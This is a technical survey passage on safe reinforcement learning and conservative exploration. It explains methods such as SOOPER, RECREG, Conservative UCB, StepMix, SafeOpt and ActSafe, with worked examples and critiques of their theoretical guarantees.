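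SAILR did much better than this in simulated robot tasks. It had only a small fraction of the unsafe training runs that standard methods had, and its final policy could run safely without overrides. But Wendl and colleagues object that good performance depends on overrides becoming less likely over time, and that the theory gives no conditions under which this happens.

If the fallback has special actions, such as a kill switch, then in every state where the check might reject a proposal, the learner must also have an action that the check would accept. Otherwise it cannot learn to avoid the penalty in that state.

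The other three methods give weaker assurances. The *Recovery RL* update does not discourage overrides that lead to a good reward. A fully trained RECREG learner proposes only permitted actions in states that have any, but some states may have none. RECREG's safety theorem covers the task policy and the overrides together. SOOPER's theorems do too, so its check has to stay in place after training.

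### SOOPER: keeping a running account of cost

Wendl and colleagues give each episode a cost budget d. Before every action, SOOPER adds what the episode has cost so far to a cautious forecast of what is still to come. The proposed action goes ahead only if

c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁ + γᵗ·Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d

where Q is the forecast cost of taking the proposed action and following the fallback afterwards. Otherwise the fallback acts.

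Ideally, the forecast would use the worst model that still fits the data, but searching all such models is intractable. SOOPER instead uses its central model and adds a penalty to the cost of each step, proportional to the model's uncertainty at that step. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, the resulting forecast is never below the worst-case forecast.

Suppose the budget is 10, the episode has cost 4 so far and γᵗ is 0.9. The model forecasts a further cost of 5, and the uncertainty penalty adds 2. The total is 4 + 0.9 × 7 = 10.3, which exceeds the budget, so the fallback takes over. After more episodes, new data reduces the penalty to 1. The total for the same action is then 9.4, so the learner can take it.

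SOOPER trains the task policy between episodes, in simulations run with the learned model. If the learner proposes an action that would fail the check, the simulated episode ends and the learner receives the lowest total reward that the fallback could earn from that state under any plausible model. An inflated estimate would teach the learner to seek overrides. Mistakes in simulation harm nobody, and the simulated problem has no separate cost constraint, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it.

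Without an incentive to explore, the learner might settle for what the check currently allows, even if the best safe policy lies outside it. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for visiting states and actions where the model is uncertain. It chooses the policy that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ·rₜ + (γᵗ·λ₁ + γᵗᐟ²·λ₂)·σₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward in the simulated problem and σₜ is the model's uncertainty at step t. The term with λ₁ rewards ordinary exploration. The term with λ₂ rewards expansion, which means collecting data that will later allow the check to accept more actions. Its weight falls more slowly over an episode. With γ at 0.99, γᵗ is 0.13 at step 200, while γᵗᐟ² is still 0.37.

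Many earlier methods expand the safe set in a separate phase that ignores reward, so they can guarantee a good policy only at the end of learning. SOOPER expands the safe set and pursues reward at the same time, which lets Wendl and colleagues also bound the reward lost during learning.

### SOOPER's two theorems

The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof is an induction like the one in the previous section, with the remaining budget in place of the recoverable set. It rests on four assumptions:

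- The random disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve with a fixed variance.
- The dynamics, rewards, costs and model uncertainty change smoothly from one state or action to the next, and the designer knows limits on how fast they change.
- The dynamics are regular enough to learn from limited data, with a known bound on their complexity.
- The fallback meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. From every state, its expected cost is also no higher than that of the best safe policy.

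The last assumption is the most demanding, because it must hold even in states that the fallback would never normally visit. Assuming that the constants are known is also a problem, since nobody can read them directly from a real car.

The second theorem limits the regret relative to the best policy within the budget. After N episodes,

regret = O(Γ^(7/2) · √N)

where O leaves out constant factors and Γ is the most that roughly N log N observations could reveal about the dynamics. The proof splits the regret into two parts. One is the reward lost because the learner plans with an imperfect model. The other is what even the best safe policy would lose under the check, because the cautious forecast would sometimes override it needlessly. Both shrink as the model improves.

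If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the average loss per episode. But Γ grows with the data, and under the bound the average loss goes to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N, which is 10 for ten million episodes. The theorem therefore describes the eventual result of learning under favourable conditions, and is little use for estimating how long a particular robot will take to learn.

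### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The practical version departs from the theory in some respects. It estimates the model's uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, with no proof that this captures the true error. Wendl and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They trained each fallback under altered physics, for example with a different pole length or without the forces between tyre and ground. SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout learning on all five tasks, and on each it did about as well as, or better than, every other method that stayed within the budget. The comparison included SAILR.

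In another simulated task, the learner had to swing up a pole on a cart using only three successive camera images, each 64 by 64 pixels. It again stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible performance.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car with 60 control steps per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres despite delays in its controls and position measurements. Its fallback policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout learning and ended with about twice the fallback's reward. Each contact with a tyre counted towards the limit in proportion to the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so the car could touch a tyre gently and still stay within the limit.

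Wendl and colleagues also tested individual parts of the method. When they no longer ended simulated episodes at an override, the learner received no signal that it had triggered the fallback, and its costs stayed high on two tasks. When they did end episodes at an override, the learner triggered the fallback less and less often. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that the way overrides are treated affects how much the learner depends on them.

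In a navigation task, the goal was halved in size to make it harder to find. The learner learned faster with a fallback trained on the larger goal than with a hand-written one that only braked, though both kept it safe. Task policies that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes with either fallback.

SOOPER still depends on resets between episodes. Wendl and colleagues say that learning from a single run without resets is an open problem, as is handling limits on the probability of entering particular states.

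### RECREG: learning the fallback at the same time

SOOPER needs a safe fallback before it starts, whereas Goodall and Belardinelli designed RECREG to train the fallback alongside the task policy. The fallback receives an undiscounted penalty of 1 for violating the rule, however late this happens, so it learns to minimise the probability of ever doing so.

The rule can refer to past events. In the video game Seaquest, for instance, it might require the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG adds a small memory to the state, here a step counter, so that breaking the rule means entering a forbidden state.

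The task policy learns with the zero-value rule:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) if the check accepts a

target for Q(s, a) = 0 if the check rejects a

With bounded, non-negative rewards and γ below 1, repeated updates lead to the best values that the learner can achieve using only permitted actions. The check accepts an action if the risk of taking it and then following the fallback is below the allowance for that step. RECREG can estimate this risk with three levels of prior knowledge:

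- **Exact.** The designer knows all the transition probabilities, though not the rewards. RECREG computes the safest fallback and the permitted actions in advance, so the guarantee holds from the first step.
- **Model-based.** RECREG estimates the transition probabilities by counting what happened after each action, and it uses them to calculate the risk over a limited number of steps.
- **Model-free.** RECREG builds no model. It learns the probability of a violation within a limited number of steps directly from experience, through updates similar to those of Q-learning.

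The last two assume that a dangerous state leads to a failure within some finite number of steps, as when a car that can no longer stop in time hits a wall.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact version with ProbShield, another method that uses the transition probabilities. ProbShield divides the remaining risk among the possible next states, so it can find the best policy under the overall limit. But its learner has to choose this division as well as an action, which gives it many more options to explore. The table gives the average reward and the measured probability of a safe episode, from ten training runs each. It also includes the two versions of RECREG that lack the transition probabilities.

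| Task | Safety target | RECREG, exact | RECREG, model-based | RECREG, model-free | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4; 0.951 | −22.9; 0.985 | −21.7; 0.961 | −26.0; 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00; 1.000 | 1.00; 0.998 | 1.00; 0.998 | 0.93; 0.978 |
| Coloured grid | 0.99 | 26.3; 0.997 | 23.2; 0.996 | 26.5; 0.979 | 19.0; 0.985 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995; 0.997 | 0.063; 0.984 | 0.912; 0.894 | 0.966; 0.993 |

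The exact version earned more reward than ProbShield on every task, but on media streaming it was safe in only 95.1 percent of episodes, against a target of 96 percent. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such gaps to measurement error. The standard error was 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be 96 percent, but the result doesn't confirm that the method met its target. ProbShield also fell slightly below its target on the coloured grid, by less than one standard error.

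Media streaming also violates RECREG's condition on rewards. The learner must keep a data buffer from running empty. It loses one point whenever it fills the buffer quickly and loses none when it fills slowly, so no reward is ever positive. When the buffer is nearly empty and the check rejects slow filling, that action gets a value of zero, the highest possible. The learner then has a reason to keep proposing it and leave the correction to the fallback. The proof that the learner finds the best permitted policy therefore does not apply to this task. The violation doesn't explain the shortfall in safety, though, because the safety theorem holds for any task policy.

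A version for larger problems checks actions by simulating them in a neural network model. In Seaquest, under the rule about surfacing with divers, its violation rate was 2.5 per 10,000, compared with 17.9 for an unconstrained learner, with no loss of reward. In a simulated navigation task with many obstacles, it reduced violations by almost 90%, but the reward fell from 20.6 to 7.9. Its safety guarantee holds only if the model is accurate enough.

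### Guarantees that come too late

The model-based version has a safety guarantee only after it has seen enough data. Goodall and Belardinelli require the learner to try every action in every state at least n times, where

n ≥ 2(H/ε′)² · ln( |S||A|(2^|S| − 2) / δ )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps the check looks ahead, ε′ is the acceptable error in the risk estimate, and δ is the chance that the data mislead the learner.

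Media streaming is the smallest task in the table, with 20 states and 2 actions. The check looks 5 steps ahead, and the paper sets ε′ to 0.0005. With δ at 0.0001, the formula requires about 5.4 billion tries of each action in each state, or 214 billion steps in total. The model-based version ran at about 1,300 steps per second on this task, so collecting the data would take more than five years. The actual training runs took between a few minutes and a few hours, so the theorem, which allows for the worst possible dynamics, can't explain their good results.

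The requirement also conflicts with the purpose of the check, because "every action in every state" includes the dangerous ones. To learn by counting what happens when a car accelerates one metre from a wall, the learner would have to do so repeatedly. This is only slow in a simulator, but on a real road it would cause the accidents that the guarantee is meant to prevent.

The convergence theorem for the model-free version has a similar gap. It guarantees that, with probability 1, the check eventually stops making mistakes if the learner keeps trying every action in every state forever. It doesn't limit how long this takes or how many mistakes come first, so a learner could wreck 10,000 cars before its last accident and still satisfy the theorem.

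In Small Pacman, which has 8,124 states, the versions that lacked knowledge of the environment did worse. The exact version met the safety target, which allowed violations in one episode in a hundred, and almost always collected the food. The model-based version slightly missed the target and collected the food in only about 6 percent of episodes. The model-free version broke the safety rule in more than one episode in ten. These figures come from the last 100 episodes of training, so they leave out the early period, when the estimates were least accurate.

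SOOPER's guarantee holds from the first episode because its fallback policy is already safe and its initial set of models must contain the true one. If the designer leaves the true model out of that set, the guarantee fails from the first episode.

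## Exploring without falling below a baseline

A learner can stay within every safety limit described so far and still earn very little for months. A company that already has a working controller or website may end the experiment because of that loss. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a manager who wants a learning algorithm to choose a web page's content but cannot afford to lose more than 10 percent of current revenue at any time. The algorithm must try new pages to find a better one, and each try gives up the known income from the old page.

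### A budget for experiments

Wu and colleagues turn this into a bandit problem with one baseline option and K others. Let μ₀ be the baseline's average reward and μ(aₛ) the average reward of the option chosen in round s. The learner must satisfy

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t for every round t

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to risk. The left side minus the right side is the learner's *budget*, which must never fall below zero.

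Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the baseline always returns 0.5 and α is 0.1. The required total then rises by 0.45 per round, so each baseline play adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested option may return 0, which would reduce the budget by 0.45, so the learner needs nine baseline plays before its first trial. If the trial returns 0, the learner needs nine more baseline plays before the next one. If it returns 0.4, the learner needs only one, and if it returns 1, the budget is already enough for two more trials.

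Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, use this rule in an algorithm called GenCB. It runs any ordinary bandit algorithm whenever the floor would hold even if the next reward were zero, and otherwise plays the baseline. GenCB counts the rewards actually received, so the floor holds with certainty, provided the baseline's reward is known and constant. Over T rounds,

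regret ≤ B(T) + C·Δ₀

where B(T) is a bound on the ordinary algorithm's regret, Δ₀ is the gap between the best option and the baseline, and C is a limit on the expected number of baseline plays. The price of the constraint is C·Δ₀, and it does not grow with T.

Wu and colleagues work with estimates of the average rewards instead. In each round, their algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following:

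1. Compute an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every option's average reward.
2. Select the option with the highest optimistic estimate.
3. Add up the pessimistic estimates for all plays so far and for the selected option, then subtract (1 − α)·μ₀·t.
4. If the result is at least zero, play the selected option. Otherwise, play the baseline.

With high probability, the constraint holds in every round, and after n rounds

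regret = O(√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀))

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of the same kind of algorithm without a floor. The second is the price of the constraint. It doubles if the company halves α. If the learner also has to estimate μ₀, the bound keeps the same form.

A simpler plan is to play the baseline until the reward accumulated above the floor covers the worst loss that an ordinary algorithm could cause, and then explore freely. This multiplies the main term of the regret bound by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term. Wu and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that respects the floor has worst-case regret of at least order K/(αμ₀), even if the floor applies only to the final total.

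### Why the price is often higher than necessary

The theorem's bound is little help in predicting the loss over a short period. In one simulation, the baseline averaged 0.5, one option 0.6 and three others 0.4. No algorithm can lose more than 2,000 points in 10,000 rounds of that simulation, and always playing the baseline loses 1,000. But the detailed version of the bound is about 27,500 with the simpler of the paper's two confidence intervals. In the simulations, the algorithm's average loss eventually came close to that of an unconstrained learner.

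Pessimistic estimates also rise slowly. With the same interval, an option with an observed average of 0.6 needs about 140 trials before its pessimistic estimate rises above zero. It needs about 3,100 before the estimate reaches 0.45, and until then each trial draws on the budget even though the option is good.

In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version of Conservative UCB that used the true average rewards to check the floor. It lost barely more reward than an unconstrained learner, while the ordinary version lost much more. Most of the extra loss in that test therefore came from loose estimates rather than the floor itself. Their own algorithm checks the floor using the rewards actually received, with an allowance for luck. If the most promising option fails the check, the algorithm tries another promising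 option that passes, and uses the baseline only if there is none.

They also considered a manager who checks the total only at fixed dates. In the example, a learner with a check after 100 rounds could make ten trials first and then play the baseline 90 times, which earns exactly the required 45 points. Under the stricter rule, it can make the same ten trials but must play the baseline nine times before each one. Early trials help more because the learner has longer to use what it discovers.

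Each trial also provides more information when the options share features. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* by Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) models the reward as a weighted sum of an option's features, so a trial of one advertisement also provides information about similar ones. The number of baseline plays then stays below a limit that does not depend on the length of the experiment. In a simulation with 100 options and four features, the algorithm never fell below the floor. An unconstrained learner was below it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small.

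### When the baseline teaches nothing

Playing the baseline adds to the budget, but the learner gains no information if it already knows the baseline's reward. The problem is worse when the only feedback is a preference between two items, as in the human comparisons that developers use to fine-tune language models, because comparing the baseline with itself gives a random result.

In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) instead show the baseline next to an option that the learner is uncertain about. Their constraint scores each item by its probability of beating the best one available and gives each pair the score of its better item, so any pair that includes the baseline is safe. This avoids the usual budget check, which needs absolute rewards when comparisons reveal only differences. Deb and colleagues show that with the old check, regret can grow in proportion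 to the number of rounds. With theirs, the extra regret caused by the constraint does not grow with time when an item's quality is a weighted sum of its features. The user may still see one bad answer in each pair, so the method suits settings where a bad answer does no harm as long as a good one is next to it.

A baseline is more informative if it sometimes picks each option itself. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) uses such a baseline and sets a stricter limit, allowing the total expected loss relative to the baseline to grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds. With α at 0.1 and a baseline reward of 0.5 per round, the fractional floor would permit a shortfall of 500 points after 10,000 rounds and 5,000 after 100,000. A logarithmic limit would rise by only about a quarter over the same period.

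### When switching back does not restore the budget

In reinforcement learning, an experiment can leave the system in a state where even the baseline does badly, whereas in a bandit problem the baseline earns its usual reward as soon as the learner returns to it. Suppose a shop's usual ordering rule earns 10 a day and α is 0.1, so the required total rises by 9 a day. The learner tries ordering less, and the shop runs out of stock and earns nothing that day. The usual rule takes over the next morning, but its order takes five days to arrive, and the shop earns nothing until then. Over those six days the shop falls 54 behind the required total, and it needs 54 ordinary days to make that up. In a bandit problem, it would have fallen behind by only 9, because the usual rule would have earned 10 again the next day.

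*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) defines the floor by comparing the expected reward of the sequence of policies actually used with that of the baseline from the same starting state. Using each policy's long-run average reward instead would ignore slow recoveries like the one in the shop. Using actual rewards would be too strict, because even the best policy can fall below the floor through bad luck. An average over all possible runs of the algorithm would avoid both problems, but the learner cannot estimate it from the single run it sees.

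Their algorithm, CUCRL2, works in phases, without resets between them. Before each phase, it computes an optimistic policy and a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn. For a policy with a long-run average reward of g per step,

t·g − s ≤ expected reward over t steps ≤ t·g + s

where s is the most by which the starting state can change the total. If an empty shop is the worst state for the usual ordering rule, s is 50, the income lost in five days. The check subtracts an estimate of s for every phase, because each new policy may start in a bad state. If the pessimistic total would fall below the floor, the baseline runs for the whole phase.

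Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner stays at or above the floor at every step. Regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps T, as it does without the floor. But the learner may have to run the baseline for a number of steps that also grows with √T, whereas in bandit problems that number is constant or grows logarithmically with T.

The proof also assumes a strong form of ergodicity, in which every policy eventually leads from any state to any other. A policy that never orders stock violates this, because the shop would stay empty forever. Any system that can break also violates it, which was Moldovan and Abbeel's objection to such proofs. The theorem therefore covers slow recoveries but not permanent damage. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

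They tested CUCRL2 on a simulated store with room for six items. The baseline earned an average of 0.565 per step, and the best policy 0.603. In 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 always satisfied the constraint, while the unconstrained version often broke it early on when α was small. In these runs, they re-evaluated all past policies with the latest data, which improves the estimates but is not covered by the regret proof.

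Resets make the problem much easier. If every episode begins in the same state, the effects of an experiment end with the episode, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

### A floor for every episode

A cumulative floor applies only to total reward, so a learner that has built up a surplus can then perform very badly for several episodes in a row. If the baseline earns 10 per episode and the floor is 9 per episode, the learner may follow the baseline for 90 episodes and then earn nothing for the next ten. *Conservative Bandits* permits this by design, but a hospital or an airline could hardly accept it.

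The strictest alternative applies the floor to every decision, as in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026). Surplus reward from earlier decisions then cannot offset a risky one, so if the options had nothing in common, the learner could never choose an untested option that might give no reward. The method relies on shared features, which let the learner estimate an option's reward before trying it.

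*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the expected reward of every episode to stay at or above a floor γ. One of its two algorithms, EpsMix, chooses at random between the baseline and a new, optimistic policy at the start of each episode. Suppose the baseline earns 10, the floor is 9 and the pessimistic estimate for the new policy is 0. EpsMix can then use the new policy with probability 0.1, because 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The expected reward meets the floor in every episode, but about one episode in ten may still earn nothing.

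The other algorithm, StepMix, makes the switch within an episode. It considers policies that follow the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy afterwards, and looks for the smallest h that keeps the pessimistic estimate above the floor. Suppose the estimate is 9.3 for h = 15 and 8.7 for h = 14. StepMix follows the baseline for 14 steps. At step 15 it chooses the optimistic policy's action with probability

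(9.3 − 9) / (9.3 − 8.7) = 0.5

and from step 16 it follows the optimistic policy. Early experiments therefore take place near the end of an episode, when there is less reward left to lose.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extended guarantees that hold in every episode to problems with very many states. The analysis relies on the assumption that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of each state and action. The floor applies to a separate safety score instead of the reward. The algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, gives this score a weight and searches for the smallest weight at which the pessimistic estimate of the score meets the floor. If even the largest weight fails, it runs the known safe policy.

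The table compares these results with DOPE, an earlier method that guarantees safety during training. H is the number of steps per episode, K the number of episodes, and S and A the numbers of states and actions. Δ₀ is the gap between the best policy and the baseline. κ and ξ are the margins by which the known safe policy exceeds the requirement. The bounds omit constants and logarithms, and the last one also omits a term that does not grow with K.

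| Method | Regret bound | Safe policy assumed |
|---|---|---|
| StepMix | √(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ) | A baseline that beats the floor by κ, or enough records of one |
| DOPE | (1/κ)·√(H⁶S²AK) | A known policy with margin κ |
| OPSE-LCMDP | (1/ξ)·√(d⁵H⁸K) | A known policy with margin ξ |

In the bound for StepMix, the floor adds a term with Δ₀, which does not grow with the number of episodes. In the other two bounds, the main term is inversely proportional to the margin, so halving the margin doubles that term. The difference depends on whether the floor applies to the reward or to a separate safety score. If it applies to the reward, the best policy exceeds it by at least as much as the baseline does, so the learner can use that policy freely once its estimates are good enough. If it applies to a separate safety score, the best permitted policy may meet it exactly, and a pessimistic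 check may keep rejecting that policy. Kitamura and colleagues say that nobody knows whether a method can avoid the factor 1/ξ.

Li and colleagues call their result near-optimal because the regret added by their constraint resembles a lower bound for the weaker, cumulative constraint. But the 1/κ² term in that added regret exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 1 + Δ₀/κ. If the best policy earns 20 more than the baseline (Δ₀ = 20) and the permitted loss is 1 (κ = 1), the factor is 21.

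Having a safe policy is also a demanding assumption. The number of episodes in which OPSE-LCMDP uses this policy grows only logarithmically with K, but the bound on that number includes the factor d³H⁴/ξ². With ten features, ten steps and a margin of 1, this factor is 10 million. StepMix can learn its baseline from records of an unknown safe policy, but the theorem requires on the order of H⁵SA/m² recorded episodes, where m is half the margin of that policy. With 100 steps, 1,000 states, 10 actions and m = 5, this expression equals four trillion. Li and colleagues tested with five states, five actions and three steps, where 5,000 to 8,000 recorded episodes were enough and neither StepMix nor EpsMix fell below the floor.

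### What a reward floor leaves out

Li and colleagues motivate their constraint with a robot that should not damage itself while it learns to walk. A reward floor can help prevent such damage only if the reward includes a realistic penalty for it, and that penalty may have to be very large. Suppose the baseline earns 100 per run, the floor is 90, and a new policy earns 120 when nothing goes wrong but wrecks the robot in one run out of 100. To rule out this policy, the designer has to set the penalty for a wreck above 2,880, because 0.99 × 120 − 0.01 × 2,880 = 90. If the policy instead wrecks the robot in one run out of 10,000, the penalty has to be about 300,000.

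A penalty that large makes exploration very slow. Each baseline run adds 10 to the budget, so a cumulative floor requires about 30,000 baseline runs before the learner may try anything that could wreck the robot. After that, the rule permits the trial even if a wreck is certain, because the accumulated budget covers the penalty. To prevent irreversible harm, the designer needs a separate safety constraint, such as the one in OPSE-LCMDP, or a fallback that can prevent the wreck.

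## Enlarging the region open to exploration

Overrides keep a learner in states from which the fallback can recover, and reward floors keep it close to the baseline. Neither encourages the learner to collect the data it needs to explore more of the environment. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) warns that filters which correct unsafe actions can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration. The learner may settle on the best policy in its current safe set when a much better one lies just outside it.

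Suppose a learner tunes one setting, x, of a drone's controller, and the settings from 0 to 0.3 are known to be safe. The reward is known to be 5 points per flight at x = 0 and at most 4 at x = 0.3, so even an optimistic learner stays at 0. The best setting, x = 0.5, would earn 8, but the learner needs flights near 0.3 to find out whether 0.5 is safe. The most informative flights have low reward, so the learner needs a separate incentive to expand the set of settings known to be safe.

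### SafeOpt: from one safe point to its neighbours

Sui and colleagues built such an incentive into their 2015 algorithm, SafeOpt. It applies when a learner can try any setting x at any time and measures a reward and a safety score after each trial. The safety score must not fall below a limit h. The score is unknown in advance, but its maximum slope L, the most it can change per unit of x, is known. A Gaussian process gives lower and upper bounds on both the score and the reward at every setting.

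Each round has four steps, which *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) sets out in detail:

1. Certify every setting x′ for which some setting x in the safe set satisfies l(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h, where l(x) is the lower bound on the score at x.
2. Find the *maximisers*, the certified settings that could still turn out to have the highest reward.
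3. Find the *expanders*, the certified settings where a very good measurement would certify at least one new setting.
4. Try the most uncertain setting among the maximisers and expanders.

Suppose the drone's safety score is 1.0 at x = 0, the limit is 0.4 and the maximum slope is 2. At a distance d from 0, the score is at least 1.0 − 2d. This stays at or above 0.4 as long as d is at most 0.3, so the first measurement shows that settings up to 0.3 are safe. The learner then tries x = 0.3 and measures a score of 0.9, which extends the safe set by (0.9 − 0.4)/2 = 0.25, to 0.55. The learner can now try the best setting, which is at 0.5.

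These figures hold only if the measurements are exact. If the score of 0.9 could be wrong by 0.1, the lower bound is 0.8 and the set extends only to 0.5.

An error in the maximum slope is more dangerous. If the true value is 4 instead of 2, the score at x = 0.3 could be as low as −0.2, and the learner's first step could crash the drone. Designers rarely know the maximum slope, so *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) does not use it and relies on the Gaussian process alone to decide which settings are safe. This still assumes that the Gaussian process correctly describes how quickly the score can change.

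### A gap the learner cannot cross

Suppose the drone's score falls below the limit between x = 0.8 and x = 1.2 and is high again beyond that. The table shows the learner's progress towards this gap.

| Setting tried | Score | Margin above the limit | Safe set now ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
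| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The steps shrink as the margin does, and no measurement lets the learner cross the gap. If a setting is a distance d from the nearest unsafe one, its score exceeds the limit by at most 2d, so it certifies only settings within d, which extend no farther than the edge of the gap. *BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to thermoacoustic systems, notes the same problem when the safe settings form separate regions and the starting set lies in only one of them.

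The learner is physically able to choose x = 1.5, but it has no evidence that this setting is safe. The designer could supply a second safe starting point on the far side. A fallback that can rescue the drone in mid-flight could also help, because the learner could briefly try an uncertified setting and hand over control before anything went wrong. Safety would then depend on the fallback's certificate instead of the slope.

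### Keeping a way back

A drone's controller can switch settings at once, but a rover has to drive to each new place and may be unable to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call an exploration policy *δ-safe* if, when the robot is recalled at a random moment, some return policy brings it back to its starting state with probability at least δ. The probability takes into account both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about which world it is in.

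They also show why three simpler definitions fail. The examples here are simpler than theirs.

- **Marking states as safe or unsafe.** If a path carries a 1 percent risk of a fatal fall, one trip meets a safety level of 0.9. Fifty trips have only a 61 percent chance of ending well. Safety depends on how often the policy uses the path.
- **Requiring a way back in every possible world.** Suppose a one-way door leads to a room with two exits, one of which opens onto a pit. There is always a way out, but the robot doesn't know which exit to take.
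- **Using the average of the possible worlds.** A door is either always open or always jammed, with equal probability. In the average model, each push works half the time, so ten pushes fail only once in 1,024 attempts. In reality, the robot is stuck with probability one half, however often it pushes.

Moldovan and Abbeel criticise the method of Hans and colleagues on similar grounds, because it bases its safety assessment on the best estimate of the dynamics and does not account for how uncertain that estimate is.

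Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the condition with a stricter one that is easier to compute. They use the average model but subtract a penalty wherever the possible worlds differ. For the door, the penalty is 0.5 per push, and the estimated chance of return is zero, although the true chance is one half. The stricter condition keeps the robot safe but rules out some acceptable trips. The algorithm first computes the best return policy and then the best exploration policy that satisfies the stricter condition. It handled grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells.

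Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause reduced the computation in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* by treating danger and movement separately. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows exactly where each action leads, but it has to learn a safety score for every state. It opens a state to the learner only under three conditions:

- The slope rule from SafeOpt certifies the state.
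- The learner can reach the state in one step from the current safe set.
- A path through certified states leads from there back to that set.

A rover at the top of a steep bank may therefore have to stay away from the ground below, even if it knows that ground is firm, because it could not climb back up. Among the open states, SafeMDP picks the expander whose score is most uncertain, sends the rover there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and repeats. It stops when no expander's uncertainty exceeds a chosen tolerance.

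Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state that any method could certify at that tolerance. Their method needs a safe starting set but no separate fallback, since the known return path serves as one. The result depends on deterministic movement. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the approach to random outcomes and requires both a safe arrival and a safe return.

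In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues used Lyapunov stability to bring the idea of expanding the safe region to reinforcement learning. Their method counts a state as safe if the policy provably brings the system back towards a resting point from there. As and colleagues object that the method needs a simulator that can generate data on request, so it doesn't suit a learner that has only its own experience.

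### ActSafe: expanding a set of policies

ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, certifies whole policies instead of states. It starts with at least one policy whose expected cost is within a budget d. In each episode of the first stage, it ignores reward and searches the certified policies for the one that would visit the states where its model of the dynamics is most uncertain. The new data narrow the range of plausible models, which lowers the pessimistic cost estimates and lets more policies be certified. After a fixed number of episodes, the second stage searches for the certified policy with the most reward.

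In the version that the theory covers, a new policy joins the set if

pessimistic cost of a certified policy + distance between the two policies ≤ d

The distance is a very cautious upper bound on how much the cost can rise when the actions change. For example, an episode might have 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step, slope limits of 1 for the dynamics and the cost, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the new policy's actions differ from the old one's by 0.001 at every step, the distance is already about 100, the highest cost possible. With 5 points of budget to spare, the actions may differ by only 0.00005.

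ActSafe has two guarantees, which As and colleagues prove under assumptions much like SOOPER's: smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise and a model whose error bounds hold. With high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. After enough episodes, ActSafe also finds a policy within ε of the best one reachable from its starting set in a given number of expansions, though better policies may exist beyond that region.

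The required number of episodes can be very large. It grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the sixth power alone is 10¹⁸.

The practical version needs far less data. It drops the distance rule and estimates each policy's cost directly under pessimistic assumptions about the dynamics. It can therefore train neural networks with 750,000 parameters, whereas earlier methods that expanded a set of policies worked only for policies with a few parameters.

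With Gaussian process models, ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten episodes on a simulated pendulum or a cart-pole. A version without pessimism violated the safety limits but earned more reward afterwards.

On robot navigation tasks with camera images, ActSafe violated the budget much less than three other methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. However, all the methods first collected 200,000 steps of data, only 4 percent of the training total, with no penalty for violations. A real robot would need a supervisor or a fallback during that time. As and colleagues also tried training in a simulator first and then altering the motor or the floor's damping. Pessimism mattered for a safe transfer, but it sometimes reduced reward.

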